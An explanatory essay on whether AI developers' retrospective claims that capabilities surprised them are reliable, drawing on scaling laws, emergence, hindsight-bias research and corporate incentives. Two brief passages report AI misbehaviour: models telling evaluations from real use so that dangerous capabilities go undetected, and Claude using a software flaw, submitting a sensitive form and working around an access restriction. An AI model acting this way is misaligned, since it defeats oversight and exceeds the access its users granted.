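# Reliability of AI developers' retrospective claims that capabilities surprised them

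## What developers mean when they say a capability surprised them

AI developers often report, after training a model, that it can do something they did not expect. An early example concerns GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced it, reports that GPT-2 translated French into English with a score of 11.5 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. That was far below the 33.5 of the best system trained without paired translations, but better than several others of that kind. "Performance on this task was surprising to us", the researchers wrote, because they had deliberately removed non-English web pages from the training text.

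A surprise claim is a developer's statement, made after the fact, that a model's ability was unexpected. It describes what the developer previously expected, which usually nobody wrote down at the time. People still rely heavily on such claims, including in arguments about how predictable AI is, how cautiously companies should train it, and who is responsible for what it does. To judge whether a surprise claim is true, one must first know what it asserts, which requires some background on how developers build and measure language models.

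### Loss, benchmarks and emergent abilities

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training on enormous amounts of text adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, so that the tokens that come next get higher probabilities. Loss measures the remaining error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token in a test text, averaged over all the tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, but no model achieves this on real text because, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) notes, text is partly unpredictable even for a perfect model.

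Loss falls with computing power in a very regular way. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the relation as

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power used in training, and L(C) is the loss at the end of it. The constant c is the loss that no amount of training can remove, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. The term aC^b is the part that more training can reduce; a sets its size, and b, a negative number, sets how fast it shrinks. If b were −0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in computing power would multiply this part by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. Developers estimate a, b and c from small models and use them to predict the loss of a large one, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 shortly after its training run began.

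But developers can't tell from a loss figure whether a model can add or translate, so they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score depends on how they ask as well as on the model. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and extra training that people use to bring out what a model can do. For example, researchers got GPT-2 to summarize articles by putting "TL;DR:" after each one. When they left that hint out, the average summarization score fell from 21.4 to 15.0, even though the model hadn't changed. Later techniques include showing the model a few worked examples first (few-shot prompting) and asking it to write out its reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting).

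"Emergent" is the term that most often appears alongside "surprise". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In the paper's graphs, performance stays near random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then climbs well above that level. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's argument relies on both. Whether the jumps are real or come from the choice of metric is a separate dispute, covered in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). People also use "emergent" more loosely for any ability that nobody deliberately trained for.

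One case that Wei and colleagues describe includes something close to a written expectation. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given a single worked example (the one-shot setting). Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a different design of similar size. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no such redesign, which showed that scale alone was enough. But the GPT-3 team had given no probability and hadn't ruled scale out, so it's hard to say how surprised they should have been.

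### Four claims in one word

"It surprised us that the model can do this" could mean any of the following:

- The ability appeared at all. OpenAI trained a model to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and its researchers were "very surprised that our model learned an interpretable feature": a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable.
- The ability came sooner or stronger than expected. When an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Noam Brown, a researcher there, called it "a milestone that many considered years away", in a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Noam Brown reports* (2025).
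- The ability came without targeted training. GPT-2's French is the standard case.
- People noticed the ability only after training or release. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023), a DeepMind engineer got ChatGPT to behave like a Linux terminal and compute the first ten prime numbers.

Any one of these can be true while the other three are false. Suppose a company trains a model on chess games to play chess and predicts that it will play as well as a decent club player. The company tests the model the day training ends and finds that it plays at master level. The ability was stronger than expected, but the company had expected it to appear, trained for it and tested for it immediately.

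Real cases are harder to classify. If people considered olympiad gold "years away", they presumably expected it to arrive eventually, so Brown's claim is about timing. Nobody discovered the ability by chance later, either. Brown's colleague Alexander Wei recalled, in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a feeling that "maybe it's possible" with a couple of months' push. In the thread reproduced in Willison's (2025) *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Brown wrote that the model was not olympiad-specific, but also that olympiad problems were "the perfect challenge" for the team's new techniques. Whether the ability was untargeted therefore depends on whether "targeted" refers to the model's design or to the goal of the people building it.

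The GPT-2 claim is also a little narrower than it first appears. The GPT-2 paper cites as an inspiration a 2018 model that learned to translate names between languages while training to write Wikipedia articles. The developers therefore knew that a model could learn to translate without being trained to, and they tested GPT-2 for this ability. They were surprised to find it after they had filtered foreign-language pages out of the training data.

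### Long odds, and questions nobody asked

Each of these claims is also ambiguous because researchers say they were "surprised" both by outcomes they thought unlikely and by outcomes they never considered. Only an outcome that somebody considered can be scored against a forecast.

For an outcome that somebody did consider, there is a standard measure of surprise:

surprise = −log2(p)

where p is the probability that the person gave to the outcome before learning the result. A forecast of 50% gives 1 bit, the surprise of a coin landing heads. A forecast of 10% gives 3.3 bits, and 1% gives 6.6. Every halving of the probability adds one bit. (This is the formula for loss over again, apart from the base of the logarithm: a model's loss is its average surprise at the next token.)

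If a developer made no forecast, there is no p from which to calculate surprise. Setting p to zero, which makes surprise infinite, would be a mistake because it implies that the developer considered the outcome and ruled it out.

An accident at OpenAI illustrates surprise at an outcome that developers hadn't considered. MIT Technology Review (2024) reports that two researchers, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, wanted to know how many example sums a model must see before it can add numbers it hasn't seen. The models memorized the examples and failed on new sums. Then the researchers accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours, and were surprised to find that the models had learned to add. They had been studying the number of examples and hadn't estimated how likely days of repetition were to help, though their habit of stopping after hours suggests that they expected little from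 continuing.

The figure also depends on how one words the outcome. Quanta Magazine reported that about 5% of the 204 tasks in BIG-bench, a benchmark for language models, showed abrupt jumps in performance as models grew. For a forecaster who had given each task an independent 5% chance of jumping, a jump on a particular task named in advance would have carried 4.3 bits of surprise. But the chance that at least one task would jump was 1 − 0.95^204, or over 99.99%, so the news that "a new ability appeared" would have carried almost no surprise. Ethan Dyer, a Google researcher who helped organize BIG-bench, told the magazine, "Despite trying to expect surprises, I'm surprised". He could have expected some tasks to jump and still been surprised by which ones did.

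### Whose surprise

Surprise depends on p, the probability a particular person gave the result beforehand. If one engineer gives a result a 50% chance and a colleague gives it 10%, the result carries 1 bit of surprise for the first and 3.3 bits for the second. A company has no single p, so "we were surprised" might describe the team that built the model, other researchers, the managers who paid for it, or whoever drafted the announcement.

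Expectations about the olympiad result differed widely. Brown wrote that it was "a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI", adding that lab staff usually know about frontier capabilities months before anyone else. The three people working on it had thought it possible and were trying to achieve it. An analyst at the research group Epoch AI looked at how Google's Deep Think model had done on the same olympiad and found little that surprised him. He had written that spring that models already available had much of what they needed to solve problems at a similar level.

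An executive who approves a training run because of a scaling law expects a better model in general, and may have no opinion about how it will do on Word in Context or in French. If the model then turns out to translate, the executive can honestly say they didn't expect it, but they had never considered the question, so no forecast failed. The public's surprise is even further removed from a failed forecast. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across several sciences, describes ChatGPT's release as surprising to many people, including AI researchers. Some of them must have been surprised because they were seeing for the first time abilities that specialists had watched grow for years.

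### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

The best-known case for taking developers' surprise seriously is *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, all at the AI developer Anthropic. They argue that large models combine a predictable loss with unpredictable specific abilities. Their explanation is that loss is an average over a very broad range of text, while any one task covers only a small part of that range. They compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day.

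Suppose one token in a million belongs to the answer of an addition problem, and a larger model's loss on those tokens falls by 5. The model has gone from being unable to add to being competent at it, but this lowers the average loss by only 0.000005, which is too small to see on the loss curve.

Performance on some tasks rises steeply as models get larger. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters get three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, but accuracy reaches 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, every version of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scores under 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter version scores 60%.

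The second half of the argument is that people can type anything into a language model, so an ability may stay unknown until somebody happens to type the right thing. Ganguli and colleagues demonstrated this by having a language model predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task they think nobody should give to one. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. It also reproduced COMPAS's racial bias, and when the prompt mentioned race, its ratio of false alarms for Black and white defendants was worse.

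The curves give limited support to any particular claim of surprise. They show that someone who extended the flat part of the line would have been wrong, but not that anyone made such a forecast. A team that tested the 13-billion-parameter model first would also have had some warning, because accuracy on addition had risen from almost nothing to 8%. The experiment on reoffending supports the narrower point that developers release models without knowing much of what they can do. The evidence for that seems strong, since the researchers had to test the model to find out.

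### Surprise as part of the definition

Wei and colleagues define emergence without reference to anyone's state of mind, but an older test requires an observer to be surprised. In the 1990s, researchers in artificial life, who build simulated ants, birds and wasps, often called any striking behaviour emergent. *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, 1999) proposed a test with three conditions: a designer specifies a system through local interactions in one language; an observer who knows the design describes the system's overall behaviour in another language; and the link between the design and the behaviour is not obvious to the observer, "who therefore experiences surprise".

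They tried the test on known cases. Langton's ant, a dot that turns left or right according to the colour of its square, passes because it ends up building an endless repeating "highway". A robot that follows walls by combining wall-seeking with obstacle avoidance fails because anyone who knows the two rules can work out the result. Simulated flocking passed in 1987 but arguably no longer does, since computer animators have made it familiar.

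If emergence works like this, it is a relation between a system and an observer, and it can end once the observer is no longer surprised. No graph of performance against scale could establish it. An ability might be emergent for a newcomer but not for the engineer at the next desk, which again raises the question of whose surprise counts. Ronald and colleagues wrote that a researcher who takes this view would want to document her expectations before diagnosing emergence.

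Every capability of a language model passes the test, which is a weakness. Developers specify an architecture and a training procedure, users observe essays and translations, and nobody can trace one to the other. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, had already given the label to simple neural networks that read handwriting. They also described an engineer who evolves a cleaning robot, measures that it picks up 72% of the rubbish, and is still amazed each time she thinks about it, even though it works as intended. They called this amazement at not understanding a mechanism "unsurprising surprise", and a person can feel it even after forecasting the result perfectly. Some AI developers' claims of surprise are probably of this sort, and a recorded forecast would neither confirm nor refute them.

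### What depends on the answer

The different claims call for different safety precautions. If abilities can appear with no sign in smaller models, tests on smaller models can't show that a larger one is safe, so developers need to test during training and leave a safety margin. If abilities only arrive early, better forecasting might be enough. If they come without targeted training, leaving a dangerous subject out of the training goals offers limited protection. If people discover them late, testing has to continue after release, with good elicitation. CSET worries mostly that a sudden dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting critical software flaws, could leave too little time to put safeguards in place.

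Governments are already acting on views about whether capabilities arrive by surprise. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench useless measures and those who wait may leave society exposed. It warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. It also reports that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions are starting to turn such practices into law. According to CSET, the US House Science Committee described the work of Wei and colleagues as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", which goes well beyond what the critics had shown.

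Liability for negligence commonly depends on whether a reasonable person in the developer's position should have foreseen the harm. A developer's sincere surprise doesn't settle this, since people can fail to foresee what they should have, and it may even count against the developer. Ronald and Sipper, writing about robots and anti-lock brakes, expected surprising behaviour to lead to product liability suits, and argued that any product containing emergent technology should face a stringent review of its testing before launch. On that reasoning, a company that has announced several surprises has shown that it knows its models produce them, and a court could reasonably ask what it did to look for others.

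## How memory changes what people think they expected

Without a written forecast, a developer's claim to have been surprised depends on someone's memory of an earlier opinion. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested this kind of memory by asking people to write down a forecast and then, once the result is known, to recall it. People make sincere mistakes, and most of these reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to remember having expected the result more than they did.

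Hindsight bias tends to make people forget how surprised they were. If this were the only memory error, a developer who still reports surprise would probably have felt it at the time. But some experiments have found the opposite error, in which people remember an unexpected result as even less expected than it was. How far to trust a surprise claim therefore depends partly on how common that error is.

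### Remembering a forecast

Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. After the trips, they unexpectedly gave 116 of the students the same questionnaire and asked them to repeat their original answers. Students who couldn't remember an answer had to give the probability they would have given at the time. The students then marked which events they thought had happened.

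For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered higher probabilities than they had given. The error was more common after a long wait: 67% of students showed it after two weeks, and 84% after three to six months. (With groups this small, that difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.) Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the median answers for these events, with both probabilities in percent:

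remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability

On this line, a student who had given an event a 10% chance would remember having given it about 58%. This reduces the event's surprise from 3.3 bits to 0.8 bits. These figures are rough because some of the medians come from five or fewer answers.

The students had met some big surprises. They reported that 10% of the events they had given no chance had happened, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But very few of the events they *remembered* giving less than a 30% chance had happened, so in hindsight the year seemed to have held hardly any surprises.

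Developers who never made a numerical forecast must work out what they would have predicted, and they seem to make much the same error. Fischhoff and Beyth also questioned students who had made no forecasts before the trips. About two-thirds of these students gave most of the events that happened higher probabilities than the forecasters typically had.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, reprinted from 1975) studied such reconstructions more closely. Students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave probabilities to four possible outcomes. One group read only the account, while four others also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred. For three of those four groups, the sentence was false. Among English-speaking students, those who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory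 an average probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, across four events, announcing an outcome raised the probability students gave it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Students couldn't undo the effect when they tried. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told. In a third, students who knew the outcome guessed what uninformed students had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points.

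Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account of the war mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who didn't know the outcome rated this fact's relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the British had won rated it at 5.78. A developer looking back over old test results could easily give them more weight in the same way. Anyone who knows that the largest GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers sees a smaller version's score of 8% as a clear sign of what was coming. An engineer who thought little of that score at the time may sincerely remember having taken it seriously.

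Later attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 people and a medium-sized effect, and two failures. The failures are less worrying because the case for hindsight bias also rests on other study designs. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 scholarly papers that deal with it, including studies of medical diagnosis, auditing and labour disputes.

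Expertise doesn't seem to reduce hindsight bias much. Roese and Vohs describe two meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies). The earlier one found less bias among experts, but the later one, which covered more studies and defined expertise more strictly, found no relation. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect either. None of these experiments tested AI developers on their own forecasts, but there is little reason to think their knowledge of neural networks would protect them.

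### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components. Suppose an engineer gives a new model a 20% chance of passing a law exam, and it passes. If she now remembers having said 60%, that is memory distortion ("I said it would happen"). If she thinks any model of that size was bound to pass, she is judging inevitability ("It had to happen"). If she believes she personally could see it coming, she is judging foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"). Only memory distortion appears directly as a difference between a written forecast and a later recollection.

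These components can come apart, as a study during the COVID-19 pandemic found. In the summer of 2020, Giroux, Derksen and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19*, had people in Canada and the United States estimate future case and death counts in six countries. Each person made 24 estimates. Eight to ten weeks later, the researchers showed them the current counts and asked them to recall what they had estimated. The 175 people in the analysis remembered their estimates as closer to the real counts than they had been. Yet they rated the pandemic itself as unforeseeable and avoidable, and these ratings generally didn't change between the two sessions. (The first session took place after the pandemic had begun, so nobody rated its foreseeability in advance.)

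A person can sincerely say "I never could have seen this coming" while remembering their own estimates as more accurate than they were. Many claims of surprise are about whether an ability was foreseeable. A developer who says that nobody could have predicted an ability hasn't said what probability they gave it, and if asked for a number, they may well name one higher than their original estimate.

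Paying people for accurate answers doesn't eliminate the distortion. *Hindsight bias causally decreases trust in government* reports an experiment with 778 people in March and April 2020 that rewarded accurate recall. In April, participants still thought they had supported stricter measures in March than they had. In a separate study of pandemic memories, described in CIDRAP's *Partial recall*, an offer of payment somewhat reduced the errors. The researchers took this as a sign that people's attitudes to vaccination were causing the errors. If so, some of the errors reflect what people would like to have thought, and people can remember more accurately when they have a reason to try.

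### When surprise makes people remember expecting less

Some invented numbers show why hindsight bias seems to support claims of surprise. Of 200 developers, 100 thought an ability very unlikely and 100 thought it likely. The ability then appears. Because of hindsight bias, only 60 of the first group say they were surprised, along with 5 of the second. A developer who claims surprise is then 12 times as likely to come from the first group as from the second, so the claim is good evidence that the developer thought the ability unlikely. But if the result is so striking that some people in the second group wrongly remember having thought it unlikely, and 30 of that group say they were surprised, the ratio falls to 2 and the claim is much weaker evidence.

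Some evidence supports this reversed hindsight bias. *I could never have expected it to happen* (Mazursky and Ofir, 1990) reports three experiments in which people recalled their earlier judgments after an unexpected event. In all three, their recollections shifted away from the actual outcome rather than toward it.

Fischhoff and Beyth's data contain a hint of the same thing. For events that didn't happen, about 60% of one class of 41 students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. Fischhoff and Beyth noted that Nixon's trips had produced fewer concrete results than many observers expected. The students may have remembered being surprised by this and adjusted their recollections to fit, though random error could explain part of the pattern.

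In *The Role of Surprise in Hindsight Bias*, the psychologists Müller and Stahlberg propose three ways in which surprise could affect how people reconstruct a forecast. People may take the feeling itself as evidence that their forecast was far off. Surprise also makes them look for an explanation of the result. Finally, it biases that search, because surprised people more easily remember reasons for having expected something else.

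*Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) describes a theory by the psychologist Mark Pezzo that distinguishes people's initial surprise at a result from the surprise that remains after they try to explain it. If they find a good explanation, the surprise fades and they show ordinary hindsight bias. If they don't, they show little or no bias, or even the reverse.

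Two experiments in the same review fit this theory. In one, people watched animations of traffic, some of which ended in a crash, and then judged when a first-time viewer would realize that a crash was coming. They thought the viewer would notice sooner than they had if the crash was moderately surprising, but later if it was very surprising. In the other experiment, people read about a fictional battle and then learned who had won. When the background facts favoured the losing side, they thought an uninformed reader would have found the actual result less likely than the alternative. But both experiments asked about someone else's expectations, and neither compared people's memories with forecasts they had written down, which is the comparison that matters most for a surprise claim.

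Other psychologists have disputed whether the reversal happens. Melvin Mark and Steven Mellor answered Mazursky and Ofir in 1994 with a paper that called it a "purported reversal" in its title, and Ofir and Mazursky returned to the question in 1997. In *Hindsight Bias*, Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) wrote that the effect of surprise had turned out to be "quite complex", though they also reported that three experiments had supported Müller and Stahlberg's model. The reversal probably happens, but under narrower conditions than ordinary hindsight bias, and far fewer studies support it.

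AI development seems to meet those conditions fairly often. Pezzo's theory predicts a reversal when people can't explain a result: they remember giving it lower odds than they did. Developers generally can't trace how training produced a particular ability. Ronald and Sipper's engineer, who is amazed by her cleaning robot each time she thinks about it, might mistake that amazement for a memory of what she expected. If she gave the robot a 50% chance of working and now remembers 10%, the surprise she remembers is 3.3 bits instead of 1. Someone who gave it 2% has little room to remember a lower figure. The reversal therefore does the most damage when people who gave a result middling odds remember being shocked by it.

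A developer's claim to have been surprised still deserves some credit because it runs against the usual bias, which is to remember having expected what happened. It deserves less credit when the developer remains astonished by the capability and can't explain it, even though such claims sound the most sincere.

### People who have to answer for the result

People's wishes also affect how foreseeable they find an event. Bernstein and colleagues describe a study by Mark and Mellor of a round of layoffs. Workers who had lost their jobs rated the layoffs as less foreseeable than their unaffected colleagues or other community members did. Everyone gave their ratings after the layoffs, so the laid-off workers may really have had less warning. A stock-market game by Mark, Mellor and others avoids some of that difficulty because the researchers controlled what happened. Players who suffered a major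 loss found it less foreseeable than observers did, and less foreseeable than players with a major gain found their gain.

Other studies have found more hindsight bias after bad outcomes. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election, for example, his supporters showed more of it than his opponents did. Roese and Vohs suggest that the effect depends on whether people had some control over the bad outcome. Those who did protect themselves by saying they couldn't have seen it coming, while bystanders flatter themselves by saying they knew it would happen. If Roese and Vohs are right, this could help explain why, after an AI model does something harmful, the company often says nobody foresaw it and outside critics say it was obvious. The two could disagree this way even if they had expected the same thing beforehand.

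For welcome results, self-esteem works the other way. Business students in another stock-market game found the good outcomes of their decisions more foreseeable than the bad ones. A researcher who takes pride in a model's mathematics should therefore be tempted to claim foresight. As far as self-esteem goes, then, surprise at an impressive ability is a little more credible than surprise at an embarrassing one. (Companies can also have financial reasons to sound surprised.)

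Markman and Tetlock (2000), in *'I couldn't have known'*, tested what happens when people expect to explain themselves. They had 163 students at Ohio State University imagine investing $10,000 in one of three car companies. Some students expected an interview afterwards about how they had made their choice, and the rest believed that their answers were confidential. Some also read forecasts of good and bad developments at each company, such as turmoil in upper management. Then every student learned that the investment had gained or lost $2,000, and that something bad had happened at the company. For students who had read the forecasts, it was one of the developments in them. The students wrote down their reactions, and two judges counted excuses such as "I couldn't have known" or "If I had been given more information". The average numbers of excuses were:

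| | Forecasts had mentioned the bad news | No forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected an interview | 0.30 | 1.60 |
| Answers confidential | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Students who expected an interview and had received no forecasts made by far the most excuses. They also took the least responsibility, rating it at 8.80 on a 13-point scale, compared with 11.35 for students who expected an interview and had read the forecasts. The number of excuses did not differ significantly between students whose investment made money and those whose investment lost money, perhaps because even those who gained $2,000 saw that another company had gained $4,000.

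The students' excuses were mostly true, so this result doesn't show that people under scrutiny invent excuses. Students without forecasts couldn't have known about the bad news. Those who had read about it and expected an interview made very few excuses, perhaps because the interviewer could easily have caught a false one. Markman and Tetlock describe their students as "reasonably savvy 'intuitive politicians'", who make such excuses mostly when the excuses will hold up.

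The experimenters knew what each student had read, but regulators and courts usually don't know which early test results or internal warnings an AI developer had seen. A developer can therefore falsely deny foresight with much less risk of being caught. The experiment didn't test that situation, but it suggests that developers might make fewer false denials if they knew outsiders would read their documents from the time. Access to those documents would then help prevent false denials, as well as help outsiders check whether a denial was true.

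### Bill Gates and the biology exam

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, has at least twice told the story of being surprised by an OpenAI model. In 2022 he challenged the company to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement (AP) biology exam, which American secondary-school students take to earn university credit, without training it on the exam's questions. GeekWire reported that he wrote in March 2023 that he had expected this to take OpenAI "two or three years", and that it had taken "just a few months". The model answered 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions correctly.

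He told the story again that August, on his podcast, in a conversation with Sal Khan of Khan Academy. According to Business Insider's *'The most stunning demo I've ever seen in my life'* (2023), he now recalled thinking that the challenge would give him three years to work on HIV and malaria. In the article's account, the challenge took two months and the demonstration was in August 2022. GeekWire's report gives no month for the demonstration.

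The two versions are compatible, since three years is within "two or three" and two months is close to "a few", but both figures have changed in the direction that makes a better story. If "a few months" meant three or four, OpenAI finished 6 to 12 times faster than Gates expected in the first version. In the second, it finished 18 times faster. The reporter may have caused some of the change, since the article quotes Gates on the three years but paraphrases the two months and the date. It also calls the model ChatGPT, which OpenAI didn't release until November 2022.

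None of this matters much to whether Gates was surprised, since in both versions he expected to wait years and waited months. The more important weakness is that both versions date from after the demonstration, when he already knew the result and had described the experience as "stunning". Only a message from the time of the challenge could show whether he had expected to wait two years, three, or less.

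The dates matter more for working out what OpenAI itself expected. Counting back two months from August puts the challenge in June 2022, and counting back three or four puts it in May or April. A model can improve a good deal in a month or two of training, and neither article reports what OpenAI's models could already do when Gates set the challenge. If one of those models was already close to passing, its developers may have expected to succeed within months, while Gates expected to wait years.

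## What companies gain or lose by claiming surprise

Even developers who remember their expectations perfectly may have reasons to misreport them. Sounding surprised can help their companies attract attention, money and staff. But companies also want customers and regulators to believe that they know what they are building. How much to trust a claim of surprise depends on how often these pressures lead developers to feign surprise or hide it.

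### How far a claim should move a listener

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a figure on this. In odds form it is

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × P(claim if surprised) / P(claim if not surprised)

The odds are the probability that the developer was surprised divided by the probability that they weren't, so a probability of 50% gives odds of 1 and 75% gives odds of 3. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often surprised developers make the claim as unsurprised ones.

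Suppose a listener starts at 50%, and 90% of surprised developers say so. If 30% of unsurprised developers say so too, the ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, and the claim raises the probability to 75%. If 80% of them say so, the ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and the probability rises only to 53%. The same rule works for silence. Here are both cases, along with one in which admitting surprise is embarrassing and few developers do it:

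| Surprised developers who say so | Unsurprised developers who say so | Probability of surprise after a claim | Probability of surprise after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |

I.e. a claim is most convincing when it costs something to make, but then silence shows very little, because most surprised developers are silent too. (All these figures are invented. Real ones would be hard to get, since one would first have to know who was surprised.)

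A motive to sound surprised can push the ratio down towards 1, where the claim carries no information. The ratio falls below 1 only if unsurprised developers claim surprise more often than surprised ones do. So a listener who learns that a company gains from sounding surprised should move their estimate that it was surprised back towards 50%, but has no reason yet to go lower.

Several employees making the same claim may add little evidence beyond the first claim. If the odds start even and each claim has a likelihood ratio of 3, two independent claims would multiply the odds by 9 and bring the probability to 90%. If both employees are repeating a line from the press office, the probability stays at 75%, the same as after one claim.

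### Reasons to sound surprised

Claiming surprise makes a result more newsworthy. When Noam Brown announced OpenAI's olympiad result, he wrote that it had surprised even many of the company's own researchers. It was also true that a small team had thought gold might be possible and had then achieved it, but saying that instead would have made the result sound like a smaller event.

Claiming surprise may also help a company raise money. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public in October 2026, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Investors who buy the shares are paying largely for models that don't exist yet. If the last model exceeded its developers' expectations, they can hope the next one will too. Anthropic encouraged such hopes in the filing without claiming surprise. *Anthropic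 is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes a passage from it about a "molecular machine" that Claude, the company's model, had discovered and that might one day be useful for gene editing.

There is less evidence on recruitment. The State of AI, a news site, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, which the company had built partly by talking openly about danger. This shows that candour about risk can attract staff. Claims of surprise may attract them too, since researchers who want to study unexplained behaviour have an obvious reason to go where people report finding it, but this is a guess.

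Claims of surprise also support arguments for regulation, because governments have a stronger case for requiring tests if dangerous abilities can arrive without warning. Ganguli and colleagues, all at Anthropic, wrote their 2022 paper on predictability and surprise partly for policymakers who wanted to regulate AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development, and TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) points out that the company released a new version of its Opus model a week later. The release can be read as hypocrisy, or as the reason for wanting a rule that binds every company, so that none has to slow down alone.

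Finally, surprise can reduce blame. Students in Markman and Tetlock's study made the most excuses when they expected to explain themselves and really had lacked the information. Companies often choose a milder word than "surprising". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. A company can fully expect behaviour that it doesn't intend, but a reader in a hurry may take "unintended" to mean that nobody expected it.

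### Reasons to sound as if one knew

In its GPT-4 report, by contrast, OpenAI advertised how accurately it had predicted the model's loss. Accurate predictions are worth publicizing because they make a developer look competent and its next expensive training run look less risky to investors.

Customers also want reassurance. A bank choosing a model to handle its clients' records doesn't want to hear that the developers keep discovering new things it can do. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing safety. In the filing, the company told investors that it had "strict guardrails" against misuse.

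The company gave a similar answer when Coxon resigned and accused it of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. Such a policy works only if the company notices a dangerous ability in time, so every admitted surprise is some evidence that the policy might fail. This gives the company a strong reason to admit as few surprises as possible.

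Executives may also want to seem sober. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, urged people to avoid thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way" and complained that sensational social-media accounts had discredited the subject. An executive who holds that view and has predicted rapid progress for years gains little by saying the latest model surprised him.

Ganguli and colleagues argued that developers can predict a model's loss but not its particular abilities. A company can use this argument to claim foresight to investors and surprise to everyone else. The argument may be true even though it is convenient for the company.

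### The case that surprise is salesmanship

*A natural language interface for everyday life* (Zhang, Blodgett and Markl, 2026) examines how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta describe their models on their websites, concentrating on models from 2024 and 2025. For example, OpenAI's page for GPT-5 lists "poetry" alongside "understanding cancer risk", as though they were the same kind of thing. The paper argues that such descriptions extend an older habit of treating parts of a person's life as separate skills with a market price. It argues that this helps to justify the accumulation of capital and makes it harder for people to contest their working conditions, whether or not the descriptions are true.

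Some earlier research they review bears more directly on surprise. Almost any task can be framed as predicting the next token, so a language model has no obvious use until somebody proposes one, and companies that depend on venture capital have to keep proposing more. Hong, whom they cite, argues that developers and investors drive public dramas over whether AI is really intelligent, and that these dramas set people's expectations of it. Others observe that hopeful and fearful stories about AI both rest on the assumption that it is here to stay, which helps justify investing in it.

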